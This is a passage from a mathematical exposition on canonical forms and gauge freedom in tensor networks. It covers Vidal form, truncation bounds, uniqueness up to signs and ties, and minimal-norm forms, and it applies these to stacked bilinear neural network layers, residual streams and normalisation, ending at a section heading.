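Each $\lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix of the Schmidt values of bond $k$, and each $\Gamma_k$ is a core. Vidal wanted to simulate quantum computers on ordinary ones. A quantum gate acting on two neighbouring particles changes only their two cores and the $\lambda$ between them, and the update takes on the order of $r^3$ operations, however long the chain is. So a quantum computation whose Schmidt ranks stay small offers no exponential advantage over a classical one.

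To compute the form, start from a right-canonical chain with cores $B_1,\dots,B_d$:

1. Reshape the first core into a matrix and decompose it as $A_1\lambda_1V_1^\top$. Set $\Gamma_1=A_1$.
2. Multiply $\lambda_1V_1^\top$ into $B_2$. Reshape the result so that the left bond and the open index label the rows, and decompose it as $A_2\lambda_2V_2^\top$.
3. Set $\Gamma_2(i)=\lambda_1^{-1}A_2(i)$, which divides each row by a Schmidt value of the previous bond.
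4. Go on in the same way. The last core is $\Gamma_d(i)=V_{d-1}^\top B_d(i)$.

Step 3 divides by the singular values, so any that are exactly zero have to be dropped as they arise. The right-canonical start is essential for the same reason as in compression. It keeps both sides of the cut isometric at every step, so the diagonal matrices hold singular values of $T$ rather than of its pieces.

For the example, both bonds carry $\lambda=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the outer cores $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_3$ are identity matrices, and

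$$\Gamma_2(0)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\Gamma_2(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Entry 000 is $1\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot1=2$. The factor $\tfrac12$ is needed because the Schmidt value 2 appears on both bonds but only once in the tensor.

### Converting back, and the trouble with dividing

Each core of the Vidal form becomes isometric when it absorbs one of its neighbouring diagonal matrices:

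$$A_k(i)=\lambda_{k-1}\Gamma_k(i),\qquad B_k(i)=\Gamma_k(i)\,\lambda_k,$$

with $\lambda_0=\lambda_d=1$. The $A_k$ form a left-canonical chain and the $B_k$ a right-canonical one. (As before, the last $A$ and the first $B$ are exempt unless $T$ has norm one.) Absorbing both neighbours gives the centre core of a mixed-canonical chain. These relations also supply a test for any program that computes the form: $\sum_i\Gamma_k(i)^\top\lambda_{k-1}^2\Gamma_k(i)$ and $\sum_i\Gamma_k(i)\lambda_k^2\Gamma_k(i)^\top$ should both be the identity. In the example they are.

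Converting from $\Gamma$ to $A$ or $B$ only requires multiplying by singular values, but converting back requires dividing by them, which *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* calls "a numerical headache". Going from $A_k$ to $B_k$ by way of $\Gamma_k$ multiplies the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ by $s_b/s_a$, where $s_a$ belongs to the bond on the left and $s_b$ to the bond on the right. In double precision, the entry of $A_k$ has a rounding error of about $10^{-16}$. If $s_a=10^{-10}$ and $s_b=1$, the error in $B_k$ is about $10^{-6}$. With $s_a=10^{-14}$ it is about $10^{-2}$, and $B_k$ is no longer isometric, as later steps assume it to be.

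The review's remedy is to treat every Schmidt value below some threshold, say $10^{-8}$, as zero and shrink the bond to match. For a tensor of norm one, this threshold is a reasonable balance because division amplifies rounding errors by at most $10^8$, to about $10^{-8}$, and dropping each value changes the tensor by at most $10^{-8}$.

One can also avoid dividing altogether. The matrices $V_k$ from the procedure above are enough to write the right-canonical cores in the Schmidt basis, as $V_{k-1}^\top B_k(i)V_k$. Storing these cores, the $A_k$ and the $\lambda_k$ gives everything the Vidal form gives, and $\Gamma$ never has to appear. Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues, in *Matrix Product State Representations* (2007), define their canonical form in this spirit. Their cores satisfy the right-canonical condition, and there are diagonal matrices $\Lambda_k$ with

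$$\sum_iB_k(i)^\top\Lambda_{k-1}B_k(i)=\Lambda_k.$$

For a norm-one tensor, their $\Lambda_k$ holds the squares of the Schmidt values, so it has entries 0.8 and 0.2 for the example scaled to norm one. Vidal's $\lambda$ holds the Schmidt values themselves, so comparing the output of two programs requires knowing which convention each uses.

### How much truncation costs

We can shrink a bond by dropping its smallest Schmidt values. At a single cut, this is the best choice by the Eckart–Young theorem, and the squared error is the sum of the discarded $s_a^2$. Truncating one bond changes the Schmidt values at the others.

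Errors still add up in a controlled way. Suppose we sweep from left to right and truncate each bond as we reach it. At the first bond, call the discarded part $E_1$. It is perpendicular to everything we keep, because its left vectors are perpendicular to the left vectors we keep. Later steps only change the tensor within the span of those kept vectors, so the next discarded part, $E_2$, is perpendicular to $E_1$, and so on down the chain. Pythagoras gives

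$$\|T-\tilde T\|^2=\|E_1\|^2+\dots+\|E_{d-1}\|^2\le\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{d-1},$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the sum of the squared Schmidt values of the original $T$ that lie beyond the new size of bond $k$. The inequality holds because the earlier truncations are projections on the left-hand indices, and a projection can't increase singular values. *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* quotes a bound of twice this sum. For the one-directional sweep described here, the factor of two is unnecessary.

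We can also use the bound to choose the bond sizes. For a chain of twenty indices, to keep the overall error within one percent of the norm, we can discard $10^{-4}/19$ of the squared norm, or about $5\times10^{-6}$, at each of the nineteen bonds.

By Eckart–Young, no chain with the same bond sizes can have a squared error below any of the $\varepsilon_k$. The sweep's error is therefore at most $\sqrt{d-1}$ times the smallest possible error, a factor of 4.4 for twenty indices. The gap is usually smaller because the bound $\sum_k \varepsilon_k$ on the squared error counts the same loss more than once. If we cut both bonds of the example to size 1, the bound is $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2=1+1=2$, but the true squared error is 1 because the first truncation removes the whole second term of $T$ and leaves nothing for the second to remove.

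However, the sweep is not optimal, and the review notes that each truncation depends on earlier truncations but not on later ones. When the truncation is severe, the review recommends using the result as the starting point for an iterative method that improves one core at a time.

How far a bond can be truncated accurately depends on how quickly its Schmidt values fall. For typical ground states of one-dimensional quantum chains they fall roughly exponentially, which is why the format works so well in that field. The worst case is a bond on which all the values are equal. Halving the bond dimension then discards half of the squared norm, and there is no basis in the values for choosing which half to discard.

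### When Schmidt values tie

Change the 2 in the example to a 1, so that $T'=e_1\otimes e_1\otimes e_1+e_2\otimes e_2\otimes e_2$. Both Schmidt values on the first bond are now 1. For any angle $\theta$, define

$$l_1=\cos\theta\,e_1+\sin\theta\,e_2,\qquad l_2=-\sin\theta\,e_1+\cos\theta\,e_2,$$

and combine $e_1\otimes e_1$ and $e_2\otimes e_2$ with the same coefficients to get $r_1$ and $r_2$. Both pairs are orthonormal, and multiplying out gives

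$$l_1\otimes r_1+l_2\otimes r_2=e_1\otimes e_1\otimes e_1+e_2\otimes e_2\otimes e_2=T'$$

for every $\theta$. Each angle gives a correct Schmidt decomposition and a correct Vidal form. A program will return one of them without any warning, and which one depends on the old cores, the library and the rounding errors. Exact ties are also less exotic than they may seem, because a symmetry of the tensor can force them.

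Bases that are equally canonical at the first bond can differ in how well they compress the rest of the chain. Suppose we truncate both bonds of $T'$ to size 1, keeping $l_1\otimes r_1$ at the first. The kept term has Schmidt values $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$ at the second bond, and we must drop the smaller. The total squared error is 1 if $\theta=0$, 1.25 if $\theta=30°$ and 1.5 if $\theta=45°$.

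The reason is that the partners of $e_1$ and $e_2$ are single products (the partner of $e_1$ is $e_1\otimes e_1$), whereas at $\theta=45°$ both partners are sums of two products. The tensor therefore contains information that singles out $e_1$ and $e_2$. The Schmidt decomposition at the first bond doesn't capture this information because it treats the second and third indices as a single index and requires only that the vectors be perpendicular.

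### The uniqueness theorem

How much freedom is left in general? Take two chains for the same tensor $T$, with cores $G_k$ and $G'_k$, and suppose that all their bonds have the smallest possible size. Then there are invertible matrices $X_1,\dots,X_{d-1}$, and only one such set, with

$$G'_k(i)=X_{k-1}^{-1}\,G_k(i)\,X_k,\qquad X_0=X_d=1.$$

In other words, gauge transformations are the only way in which the two chains can differ.

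The proof is short. At bond $k$, the two chains factor the same reshaped matrix as $L_kR_k$ and $L'_kR'_k$. Because the bond has minimal size, the columns of $L_k$ are linearly independent, and so are those of $L'_k$. Both sets span the column space of the same matrix, so $L'_k=L_kX_k$ for exactly one invertible $X_k$. Now write $L_k$ and $L'_k$ in terms of the previous bond. For every value of $i$,

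$$L_{k-1}X_{k-1}G'_k(i)=L_{k-1}G_k(i)X_k.$$

The columns of $L_{k-1}$ are independent, so we can cancel it, and what remains is the claim.

Perez-Garcia and colleagues prove a version that also covers chains with oversized bonds. They bring any chain to canonical form by inserting possibly rectangular matrices $Z_k$ and $Y_k$, with $Y_kZ_k=1$, on the bonds. Páez Velasco (2026), in *Tensor network manifolds and Riemannian fundamental theorem for tensor networks*, uses results of this kind, called "fundamental theorems", to treat each family of equivalent cores as a single point of a new space instead of picking one set of cores from it. He also sets up the geometry needed to optimise in that space. No basis has to be chosen if an algorithm only needs the best tensor, but interpreting individual bond directions still requires one.

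Now suppose that both chains are in Vidal form, with the Schmidt values of each bond in decreasing order. Both sets of left vectors are orthonormal, so $X_k$ is an orthogonal matrix. Both also diagonalise the same Gram matrix, with the same eigenvalues in the same order. Hence $\lambda_k^2X_k=X_k\lambda_k^2$, or entry by entry,

$$(s_a^2-s_b^2)\,(X_k)_{ab}=0.$$

The entry $(X_k)_{ab}$ must be zero whenever $s_a\ne s_b$. If all the Schmidt values of a bond are different, $X_k$ is therefore diagonal, and since it is orthogonal, its diagonal entries are $+1$ or $-1$. For complex tensors, they are phases (complex numbers of absolute value one). If a Schmidt value occurs $m$ times, the corresponding $m\times m$ block of $X_k$ can be any orthogonal matrix, which has $m(m-1)/2$ free angles.

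Perez-Garcia and colleagues summarise this as uniqueness "up to permutations and degeneracies", where a degeneracy is a tie. Sorting the values removes the permutations. The signs always remain free, because flipping the signs of $l_a$ and $r_a$ together leaves the product unchanged. "Positive along this direction" therefore has no meaning until we fix the sign by a convention, such as making the largest entry of $l_a$ positive.

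For the earlier chain of twenty indices of size 2, the left-canonical form still had 104 redundant numbers. When the singular values on each bond are distinct, the Vidal form has no redundant numbers and leaves only one sign undetermined for each of the 72 bond directions, so $2^{72}$ different sets of cores still satisfy every condition.

### Near-ties

By the theorem, the directions are unique even when two Schmidt values are as close as 1.0001 and 1. This uniqueness is of little practical use if the tensor is known only to three digits, or if another training run would have changed the third digit.

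Consider the symmetric matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+g&e\\e&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the off-diagonal error $e$, its eigenvectors are $e_1$ and $e_2$. With the error, they turn by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies $\tan2\theta=2e/g$. For $e=0.01$:

| Diagonal entries | Gap $g$ | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.6° |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 1.01 and 1 | 0.01 | 31.7° |
| 1.001 and 1 | 0.001 | 43.6° |

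The same numbers apply to the running example when $T$ has entries $T_{000}=1.01$ and $T_{111}=1$. Changing $T_{011}$ and $T_{100}$ from 0 to 0.01 alters $T$ by one percent of its norm but rotates the Schmidt vectors on the first bond by 32 degrees. The new first direction is roughly $0.85\,e_1+0.53\,e_2$, so the description "detects $i=0$" no longer fits it.

The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to matrices of any size. The sine of the angle between an old eigenvector and the new one is at most the size of the error divided by the gap between the old eigenvalue and the other new eigenvalues. For the first row of the table, the bound is 0.6 degrees, almost exactly the true angle. For the third row, it is 38 degrees, a little more than the true 32. Wedin's theorem gives a similar bound for singular vectors, using gaps between singular values.

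An error on the diagonal can instead swap the ranks of the two directions without moving either, for example by lowering 1.01 to 0.99. "The first canonical direction" then refers to a vector perpendicular to the one it referred to before. Matching directions by rank is therefore risky when comparing two networks.

Even when two directions have nearly equal Schmidt values, the plane they span can be stable. If a bond has the values 1.01, 1 and 0.2, an error of size 0.01 may rotate the first two vectors freely within their plane, but it tilts the plane by less than one degree, because the gap between 1 and 0.2 is 0.8. For such a bond, we can report the plane and the two values. The Schmidt values alone don't determine whether a gap is large enough, because that also depends on the size of the error. If the only error is double-precision rounding, a gap of 0.001 is more than large enough.

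### Choosing the smallest cores instead

The Vidal form is one rule among several. Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, propose another, which takes the cores with the smallest sum of squared entries among all gauge-equivalent ones. They work with uniform networks, which repeat one core at every position, but the idea is easy to try on the example. The best choice splits each term of $T$ evenly over the three cores, so that each contributes a factor $2^{1/3}\approx1.26$ to the first term and a factor 1 to the second. The sums of squares over all three cores compare as follows:

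| Cores for $T$ | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|
| Scrambled chain | 11 |
| Left-canonical chain | 9 |
| Minimal norm | 7.76 |

At the minimum, the two cores next to a bond are balanced:

$$\sum_iG_k(i)^\top G_k(i)=\sum_jG_{k+1}(j)\,G_{k+1}(j)^\top.$$

If the two sides differed, rescaling or shearing the bond would reduce the sum of squares. Acuaviva and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for their networks and show that the minimum is unique up to unitary matrices on the bonds, which don't change the sum. A QR sweep leaves the same kind of freedom.

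We could remove the rotation by diagonalising the balanced matrix. In the example it is already diagonal, with entries $2^{2/3}\approx1.59$ and 1, and its eigenvectors are again $e_1$ and $e_2$. In general these eigenvectors are not the Schmidt vectors, because the balanced matrix involves only the two neighbouring cores, while the Schmidt vectors depend on everything to the left and right of the cut. The two rules can therefore give different directions on a bond even when neither has tied values. For $T'$ the balanced matrix is the identity, so this rule also leaves the rotation undetermined.

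The minimal form is linked to training through weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. If a tensor train is at a minimum of its loss plus this penalty on every core, its cores must be balanced, because otherwise a gauge transformation would lower the penalty without changing the loss. Such training determines the lengths of the bond axes and the angles between them, but leaves their overall rotation undetermined.

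### Networks with loops

The main attraction of the minimal form is that it needs no cut, because it uses the norm of the cores, which is defined for any network. The Schmidt decomposition requires two parts, and cutting one bond of a chain or tree produces them. If the cores form a ring, cutting one bond leaves a single open chain. Cutting two bonds separates the ring, but the resulting Schmidt vectors belong to the pair of bonds jointly.

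Loops bring a complication of their own, which is that the smallest norm may exist only as a limit. Take a ring made of copies of a single matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}t&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}A\begin{pmatrix}t&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

As $t$ shrinks, the sum of squares falls from 3 towards 2, but no invertible gauge matrix makes it exactly 2. A ring of $n$ copies evaluates to the trace of $A^n$, which is 2 for every $t$ and for the limit, the identity matrix. Acuaviva and colleagues therefore allow limits of gauge transformations and count $A$ and the identity as equivalent.

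Discarding the off-diagonal entry is safe only if the ring is closed uniformly. Florido-Llinàs, Alhambra and colleagues (2025), in *Uniform matrix product states with a boundary*, study rings with one extra matrix inserted at a single place. With $X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, the trace of $XA^n$ is the upper right entry of $A^n$, which is $n$. If the identity matrix replaces $A$, the trace is 0. The standard canonical form for uniform rings fails here because it sets such off-diagonal blocks to zero, so Florido-Llinàs and colleagues construct a more elaborate one. Their motivating example is the W state, an equal sum of all arrangements with a single 1 among zeros. A bond of size 2 describes this state at any length if the extra matrix is included, but otherwise the bond of a uniform ring has to grow with the number of particles.

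The problem is harder on grids with two or more dimensions, where no algorithm can decide in general whether the tensors a core generates on periodic grids vanish for every grid size. No computable canonical form can therefore determine exactly when two cores give the same tensors on all these grids, because comparing a core with zero would then settle the first question. Acuaviva and colleagues instead use a stronger condition, which is decidable. They prove that two cores have a common minimal form exactly when they give the same tensor on every network that joins left bonds to right bonds and top bonds to bottom bonds, including networks that are not grids. Their algorithm reaches high precision quickly if the bonds are small, but its running time grows exponentially with the bond size in two or more dimensions. A second algorithm scales better with the bond size but worse with the precision.

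### Removing the last freedom, for privacy

The leftover signs and rotations are harmless in most computations, but Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues had a reason to remove them in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* (2024). They describe a weakness of ordinary feedforward neural networks, which is that someone who can inspect a trained model's parameters may learn things about its training data. This matters, for example, to a hospital that wants to share a model but not the patient records it was trained on.

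One defence uses gauge freedom. Training ends at one of many equivalent sets of cores, and which one can depend on the data, the starting weights and the order of the training steps. If we replace the trained cores with a representative that depends only on the function, the published parameters can't reveal anything that the function doesn't. A form with leftover freedom doesn't guarantee this. In the twenty-index chain above, the 72 undetermined signs could encode up to 72 bits of training history, and a tie leaves a continuous angle undetermined. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues therefore define a new canonical form for matrix product states that fixes the residual gauge of the forms based on singular value decompositions. They prove that tensor networks satisfy their conditions for robustness against the weakness. In experiments with matrix product states trained on medical records, they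 report large reductions in the probability that an attacker extracts information about the training data from the parameters.

The protection covers only information contained in the choice of gauge. If the function itself reveals information about a patient, for instance because it outputs an unusually high confidence for one record, every set of cores for that function reveals it too.

A complete canonical form removes, by design, any information that training left in the choice of basis, which can be a drawback for interpretability. If training tends to align a bond's axes with something meaningful, the canonical directions can recover that alignment only if it also affects the function.

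## Writing stacked bilinear layers as a tree and locating their free choices of basis

The canonical forms so far apply to chains, but most of the theory carries over to trees. A stack of bilinear layers is not a chain, but we can write it as a tree. The tree also shows which coordinates inside the network are arbitrary.

### Unfolding two layers

Take a network with two inputs whose first layer computes $h_1=x_1^2$ and $h_2=x_1x_2$:

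$$L_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second layer multiplies the two results, with $L_2=(1\;\;0)$, $R_2=(0\;\;1)$ and $D_2=1$. The output is $y=h_1h_2=x_1^3x_2$. For $x=(2,3)$ we get $h=(4,6)$ and $y=24$.

In general, write the first layer as $h_a=\sum_{ij}B_{aij}x_ix_j$ and the second as $y=\sum_{ab}C_{ab}h_ah_b$. The second layer uses $h$ twice, so we substitute the formula for $h$ twice, with new summation indices each time:

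$$y=\sum_{ijkl}T_{ijkl}\,x_ix_jx_kx_l,\qquad T_{ijkl}=\sum_{ab}C_{ab}\,B_{aij}\,B_{bkl}.$$

In this unfolded tree, $C$ is the root, and the bonds $a$ and $b$ connect it to two copies of $B$, each with two open indices for the input. Both copies have the same weights, which is called weight tying.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) describes the unfolding with a "cloning operator" that copies a vector. Copying is the only non-linear step, since doubling $x$ makes $x\otimes x$ four times as large. Everything after it is linear in each copy separately, so one can train and run the stack as an ordinary network and analyse it as a tree.

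Each added layer doubles the number of leaves, so a tree with $L$ layers has $2^L$ leaves and $2^L-1$ cores, of which only $L$ are distinct. The output is a polynomial of degree $2^L$. If three layers all have width 256, the full tensor has nine indices and about $4.7\times10^{21}$ entries, while the three distinct cores have about 50 million entries in total.

### The constant input

So far every term of the polynomial has degree exactly $2^L$, so a three-layer stack could compute $x_1^8$ but not $x_1$. Dooms and colleagues expect this to hurt generalisation, because real problems often depend on terms of low degree. They therefore add a constant to the input, as was done for biases, replacing $x$ by $(1,x)$. Each leaf that uses the constant instead of an entry of $x$ lowers the degree of its term by one, so terms can have any degree up to $2^L$.

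Later layers can also use the constant if each layer passes it on, for instance with a hidden unit that computes $1\cdot1$. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* for networks that raise each hidden unit to a fixed power. They append a row $(0,\dots,0,1)$ to every weight matrix except the last, which turns a network with biases into one without biases that computes the same function. When the power is two, these networks are bilinear stacks with $L=R$.

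The constant also lets the tree include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The term $x_a$ is linear, but it fits into the core when written as $1\cdot x_a$, a product of two inputs.

### Symmetrising each layer

We can average each core over the order of its two lower indices, as we did for a single layer. In the example, this changes the matrices for $h_2$ and $y$ from $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix}0&\frac12\\\frac12&0\end{pmatrix}$.

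After this step, $T_{ijkl}$ stays the same when we swap $i$ with $j$, $k$ with $l$, or the first pair with the second. Combining these swaps gives 8 of the 24 orderings of four indices. For three layers, the corresponding swaps give 128 of the 40,320 orderings of eight indices. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, identify this group of orderings and deliberately do not average over all orderings, because that would require the full tensor and destroy the tree.

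Stopping there has a cost. The function $x_1^2x_2^2$ has at least two trees:

- With $h=(x_1^2,\,x_2^2)$ and $y=h_1h_2$, the non-zero entries are $T_{1122}=T_{2211}=\tfrac12$.
- With $h_1=x_1x_2$ and $y=h_1^2$, they are $T_{1212}=T_{1221}=T_{2112}=T_{2121}=\tfrac14$.

Both are symmetrised layer by layer, but they have no non-zero entry in common. Gauge transformations leave $T$ unchanged, so no gauge transformation turns one into the other.

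This can happen even when every pair of consecutive weight matrices is unique up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Usevich and colleagues give an example, a network with outputs $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$ that can be built in two ways. One version computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$ as intermediate values, and the other computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. They also prove that for many architectures, including those with at least two outputs and layers that never widen, almost all choices of weights leave only finitely many such alternatives.

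A canonical form of the tree therefore fixes the basis for one tree tensor, but we can't use it to show that a different tree tensor computes the same function.

### Why a tree behaves like a chain

When we run the network, both factors of the second layer's product come from the same $h$. This creates a loop, because cutting one of the two paths leaves the layers connected through the other. Unfolding the network removes the loop. Cutting any bond then leaves two separate pieces, so every bond has Schmidt values, as in a chain. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) sets up its tree tensor networks using such cuts, and *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (2018) defines the canonical form of any loop-free network by requiring a Schmidt decomposition at every internal index.

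The sweeps carry over as well. A chain has two ends to start from, whereas in a tree we start from all the leaves and move towards a root. *A Practical Guide to the Numerical Implementation of Tensor Networks I* (2022) describes the tree this way, as branches extending from one chosen core. Suppose the part of the tree below a bond, with its leaves labelling rows and the bond labelling columns, is a matrix $M$ with orthonormal columns. Now put a core on top of two copies of $M$, and write that core as a matrix $B$ with the upper bond in the rows and the pair of lower bonds in the columns. The larger branch is $(M\otimes M)B^\top$, and

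$$B\,(M\otimes M)^\top(M\otimes M)\,B^\top=B\,(M^\top M\otimes M^\top M)\,B^\top=BB^\top.$$

If $BB^\top=I$, the larger branch has orthonormal columns too. This is the chain's induction step, with two lower bonds instead of one. It relies on the copies having separate inputs, which unfolding provides. Valverde and colleagues likewise attribute the exact canonical form of trees to the absence of loops.

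Weight tying also requires all copies of a bond to use the same basis. After symmetrisation, swapping two branches leaves the tensor unchanged, so all copies of a bond have the same Schmidt values and vectors, and one basis works for all of them.

### The free basis between layers

The first section noted that the basis between two layers is free. For layers $i$ and $i+1$, with $h$ changed to $Xh$ for an invertible $X$, the output stays the same if

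$$D_i\to XD_i,\qquad L_{i+1}\to L_{i+1}X^{-1},\qquad R_{i+1}\to R_{i+1}X^{-1},$$

because $L_{i+1}X^{-1}(Xh)=L_{i+1}h$, and likewise for $R_{i+1}$. (This $X$ is the inverse of the one in the first section.) Both branches need the same $X$, since both read the output of the same $D_i$.

To check this on the example, take

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

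For $x=(2,3)$ the hidden vector changes from $(4,6)$ to $(10,16)$. The new $L_2$ is $(2\;\;-1)$, which gives $20-16=4$, and the new $R_2$ is $(-1\;\;1)$, which gives $-10+16=6$, so the output is still $4\cdot 6=24$. If we changed $L_2$ but not $R_2$, the second factor would be 16 and the output would be 64.

The symmetrised core of the second layer changes from $C$ to $X^{-\top}CX^{-1}$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}-2&\tfrac32\\\tfrac32&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

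Before the change of basis, the layer multiplied the two hidden coordinates only with each other. Afterwards, it also squares each one. Whether two coordinates interact, or one interacts with itself, therefore depends on $X$ as well as on the network. The change of basis also changes the eigenvalues, from $\pm0.5$ to about $0.08$ and $-3.08$. It preserves only their signs and the rank, so the sizes of a higher layer's eigenvalues mean nothing until a rule fixes the basis.

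The uniqueness theorem for chains extends to trees whose bonds have minimal size, so the cores of a given tree tensor have no freedom beyond gauge transformations. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* points out that with oversized bonds, parameters that no gauge transformation relates may still give the same tensor. For example, if the second layer does not use $h_2$, the first layer can compute anything for $h_2$ without changing the tensor.

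Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer stack on photographs of house numbers, with a linear embedding before the first layer and a linear unembedding after the last. Its unfolded tree has 15 bonds, but weight tying leaves only four matrices $X$ to choose. If all four are $256 \times 256$, the free choice of basis accounts for 262,144 redundant numbers.

When a bond also carries the constant, we may want to keep the constant in its own coordinate. The allowed changes are then $h\to X'h+c$, with any invertible $X'$ and any vector $c$, so the zero point of a hidden coordinate is as arbitrary as its direction. Keeping the constant separate is only a convention, because mixing it with the other coordinates by a general $X$ also leaves the output unchanged.

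### The hidden units inside a layer

The numbers inside a layer are much less free. Write $p=Lx$ and $q=Rx$, so that the hidden units are the entries of $p\odot q$. Suppose we replace $p$ by $Ap$ and $q$ by $A'q$, and hope that some matrix $M$ satisfies

$$(Ap)\odot(A'q)=M(p\odot q)\quad\text{for all }p\text{ and }q.$$

In row $k$, the left side is a linear function of $p$ times a linear function of $q$, so its coefficient matrix has rank one. The coefficient matrix of the right side is diagonal, with the entries of row $k$ of $M$ on the diagonal. A diagonal matrix has rank one only if exactly one of its entries is non-zero, so each new unit must be a multiple of a single old one.

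That leaves reordering and rescaling the units, with $D$ compensating for both. Since multiplication is commutative, we can also swap the two input vectors of any unit. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, writes out the swap and the rescaling, which multiplies one input vector by a factor and divides the other by it. An activation function on one of the two factors, as in most gated layers, generally breaks both symmetries, although ReLU still permits positive rescalings. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that we can still reorder the units and rescale the factor that has no activation function.

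For a layer with 256 hidden units that writes to a bond of size 128, the units have 512 free scale factors and the bond has 16,384 free numbers. Only the units have a preferred set of axes. For example, if two units compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, rotating them by 45 degrees would require a unit that computes $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/\sqrt2$, which is impossible because $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is not a product of two real linear functions.

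Even so, the layer's function may not determine its units. The proof above considered all $p$ and $q$, but in a network both come from the same $x$, which allows coincidences such as

$$x_1^2+x_2^2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

A layer with this single output can use either pair of units. More outputs help make the units unique, because the same units must then produce several sums at once. For a squaring layer with three inputs, two units and two outputs, Usevich and colleagues state that the units are unique up to order and scale if the output matrix is invertible and the input matrix has rank two. The units of a squaring layer with $d$ inputs can't be unique in this sense if there are more than $d(d+1)/2$ of them.

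### Residual connections and embeddings

With a residual connection, a layer computes

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+D_i(L_ix_i\odot R_ix_i).$$

The running sum is the residual stream. Suppose we use the basis $X$ before the layer and $Y$ after it. We can change $D_i$ to produce its output in the new basis, but the skip path still contributes $Xx_i$ instead of the required $Yx_i$. So $Y=X$, and all layers share one change-of-basis matrix. *ARO* (2026) describes the corresponding freedom in transformers as a coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

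We could still use a different basis at each depth by inserting $YX^{-1}$ into the skip path, which changes the architecture but preserves the function. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a method for compressing language models, modifies skip connections with orthogonal matrices. A canonical form that puts every bond into its own Schmidt basis leaves a matrix on every skip path, because the Schmidt vectors generally differ from one depth to the next.

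The allowed choices of the shared $X$ then depend on how the stream begins. If the raw input enters the stream directly and we keep its coordinates fixed, then $Xx=x$ for every $x$, so $X=I$. A learned embedding matrix $E$ removes this restriction, because we can replace $E$ by $XE$ and the unembedding $U$ by $UX^{-1}$, which changes the coordinates of the stream but not those of the pixels or words. Some networks save parameters by setting $U=E^\top$. To preserve this equality when $E$ has full rank, $X$ must be orthogonal, meaning $X^{-1}=X^\top$.

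### Normalisation

Deep networks usually rescale the vector before each layer to control its size. RMSNorm, the common choice in language models, divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. If we stretch the first coordinate of $x=(3,4)$ by 2, normalise, and then undo the stretch, we get 0.69 times the result of normalising $x$ directly. For $x=(4,3)$ the factor is 0.59. Since the factor depends on the input, no fixed weight matrix can correct for it.

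Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so they pass through the normalisation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses this to multiply the stream by an orthogonal matrix without changing the model's output, with the surrounding matrices absorbing the rotation. To use a general invertible matrix, *DOTResize* (2025) takes its QR decomposition, passes the orthogonal factor through the normalisation and applies the triangular factor afterwards. Rescaling the whole stream also leaves the output unchanged if every layer normalises its input.

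RMSNorm often comes with a learned scale for each coordinate. The next layer's weights can absorb these scales, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so they don't single out those coordinates. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. The neighbouring linear maps can absorb that step too, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

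*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses both kinds of freedom in one proof about transformers. It applies an orthogonal matrix to the residual stream but only a permutation to the hidden units, because their activation function acts entry by entry.

Normalisation restricts $X$ only if it depends on the individual input. During training, Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over many examples. After training, they multiply this single number into a neighbouring matrix, and every invertible $X$ is available again.

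For three layers of width 256 with an embedding and an unembedding, except in the last row, the cases compare as follows:

| Network | Allowed changes of basis | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stack | a separate invertible matrix for each of four bonds | 262,144 |
| Residual stream, learned embedding | one shared invertible matrix | 65,536 |
| The same with $U=E^\top$ | one shared orthogonal matrix | 32,640 |
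| The same with separate $E$ and $U$, and RMSNorm before every read | one shared orthogonal matrix and an overall scale | 32,641 |
| Residual stream that starts from the raw input | none | 0 |

### Does a residual stream fix the gauge?

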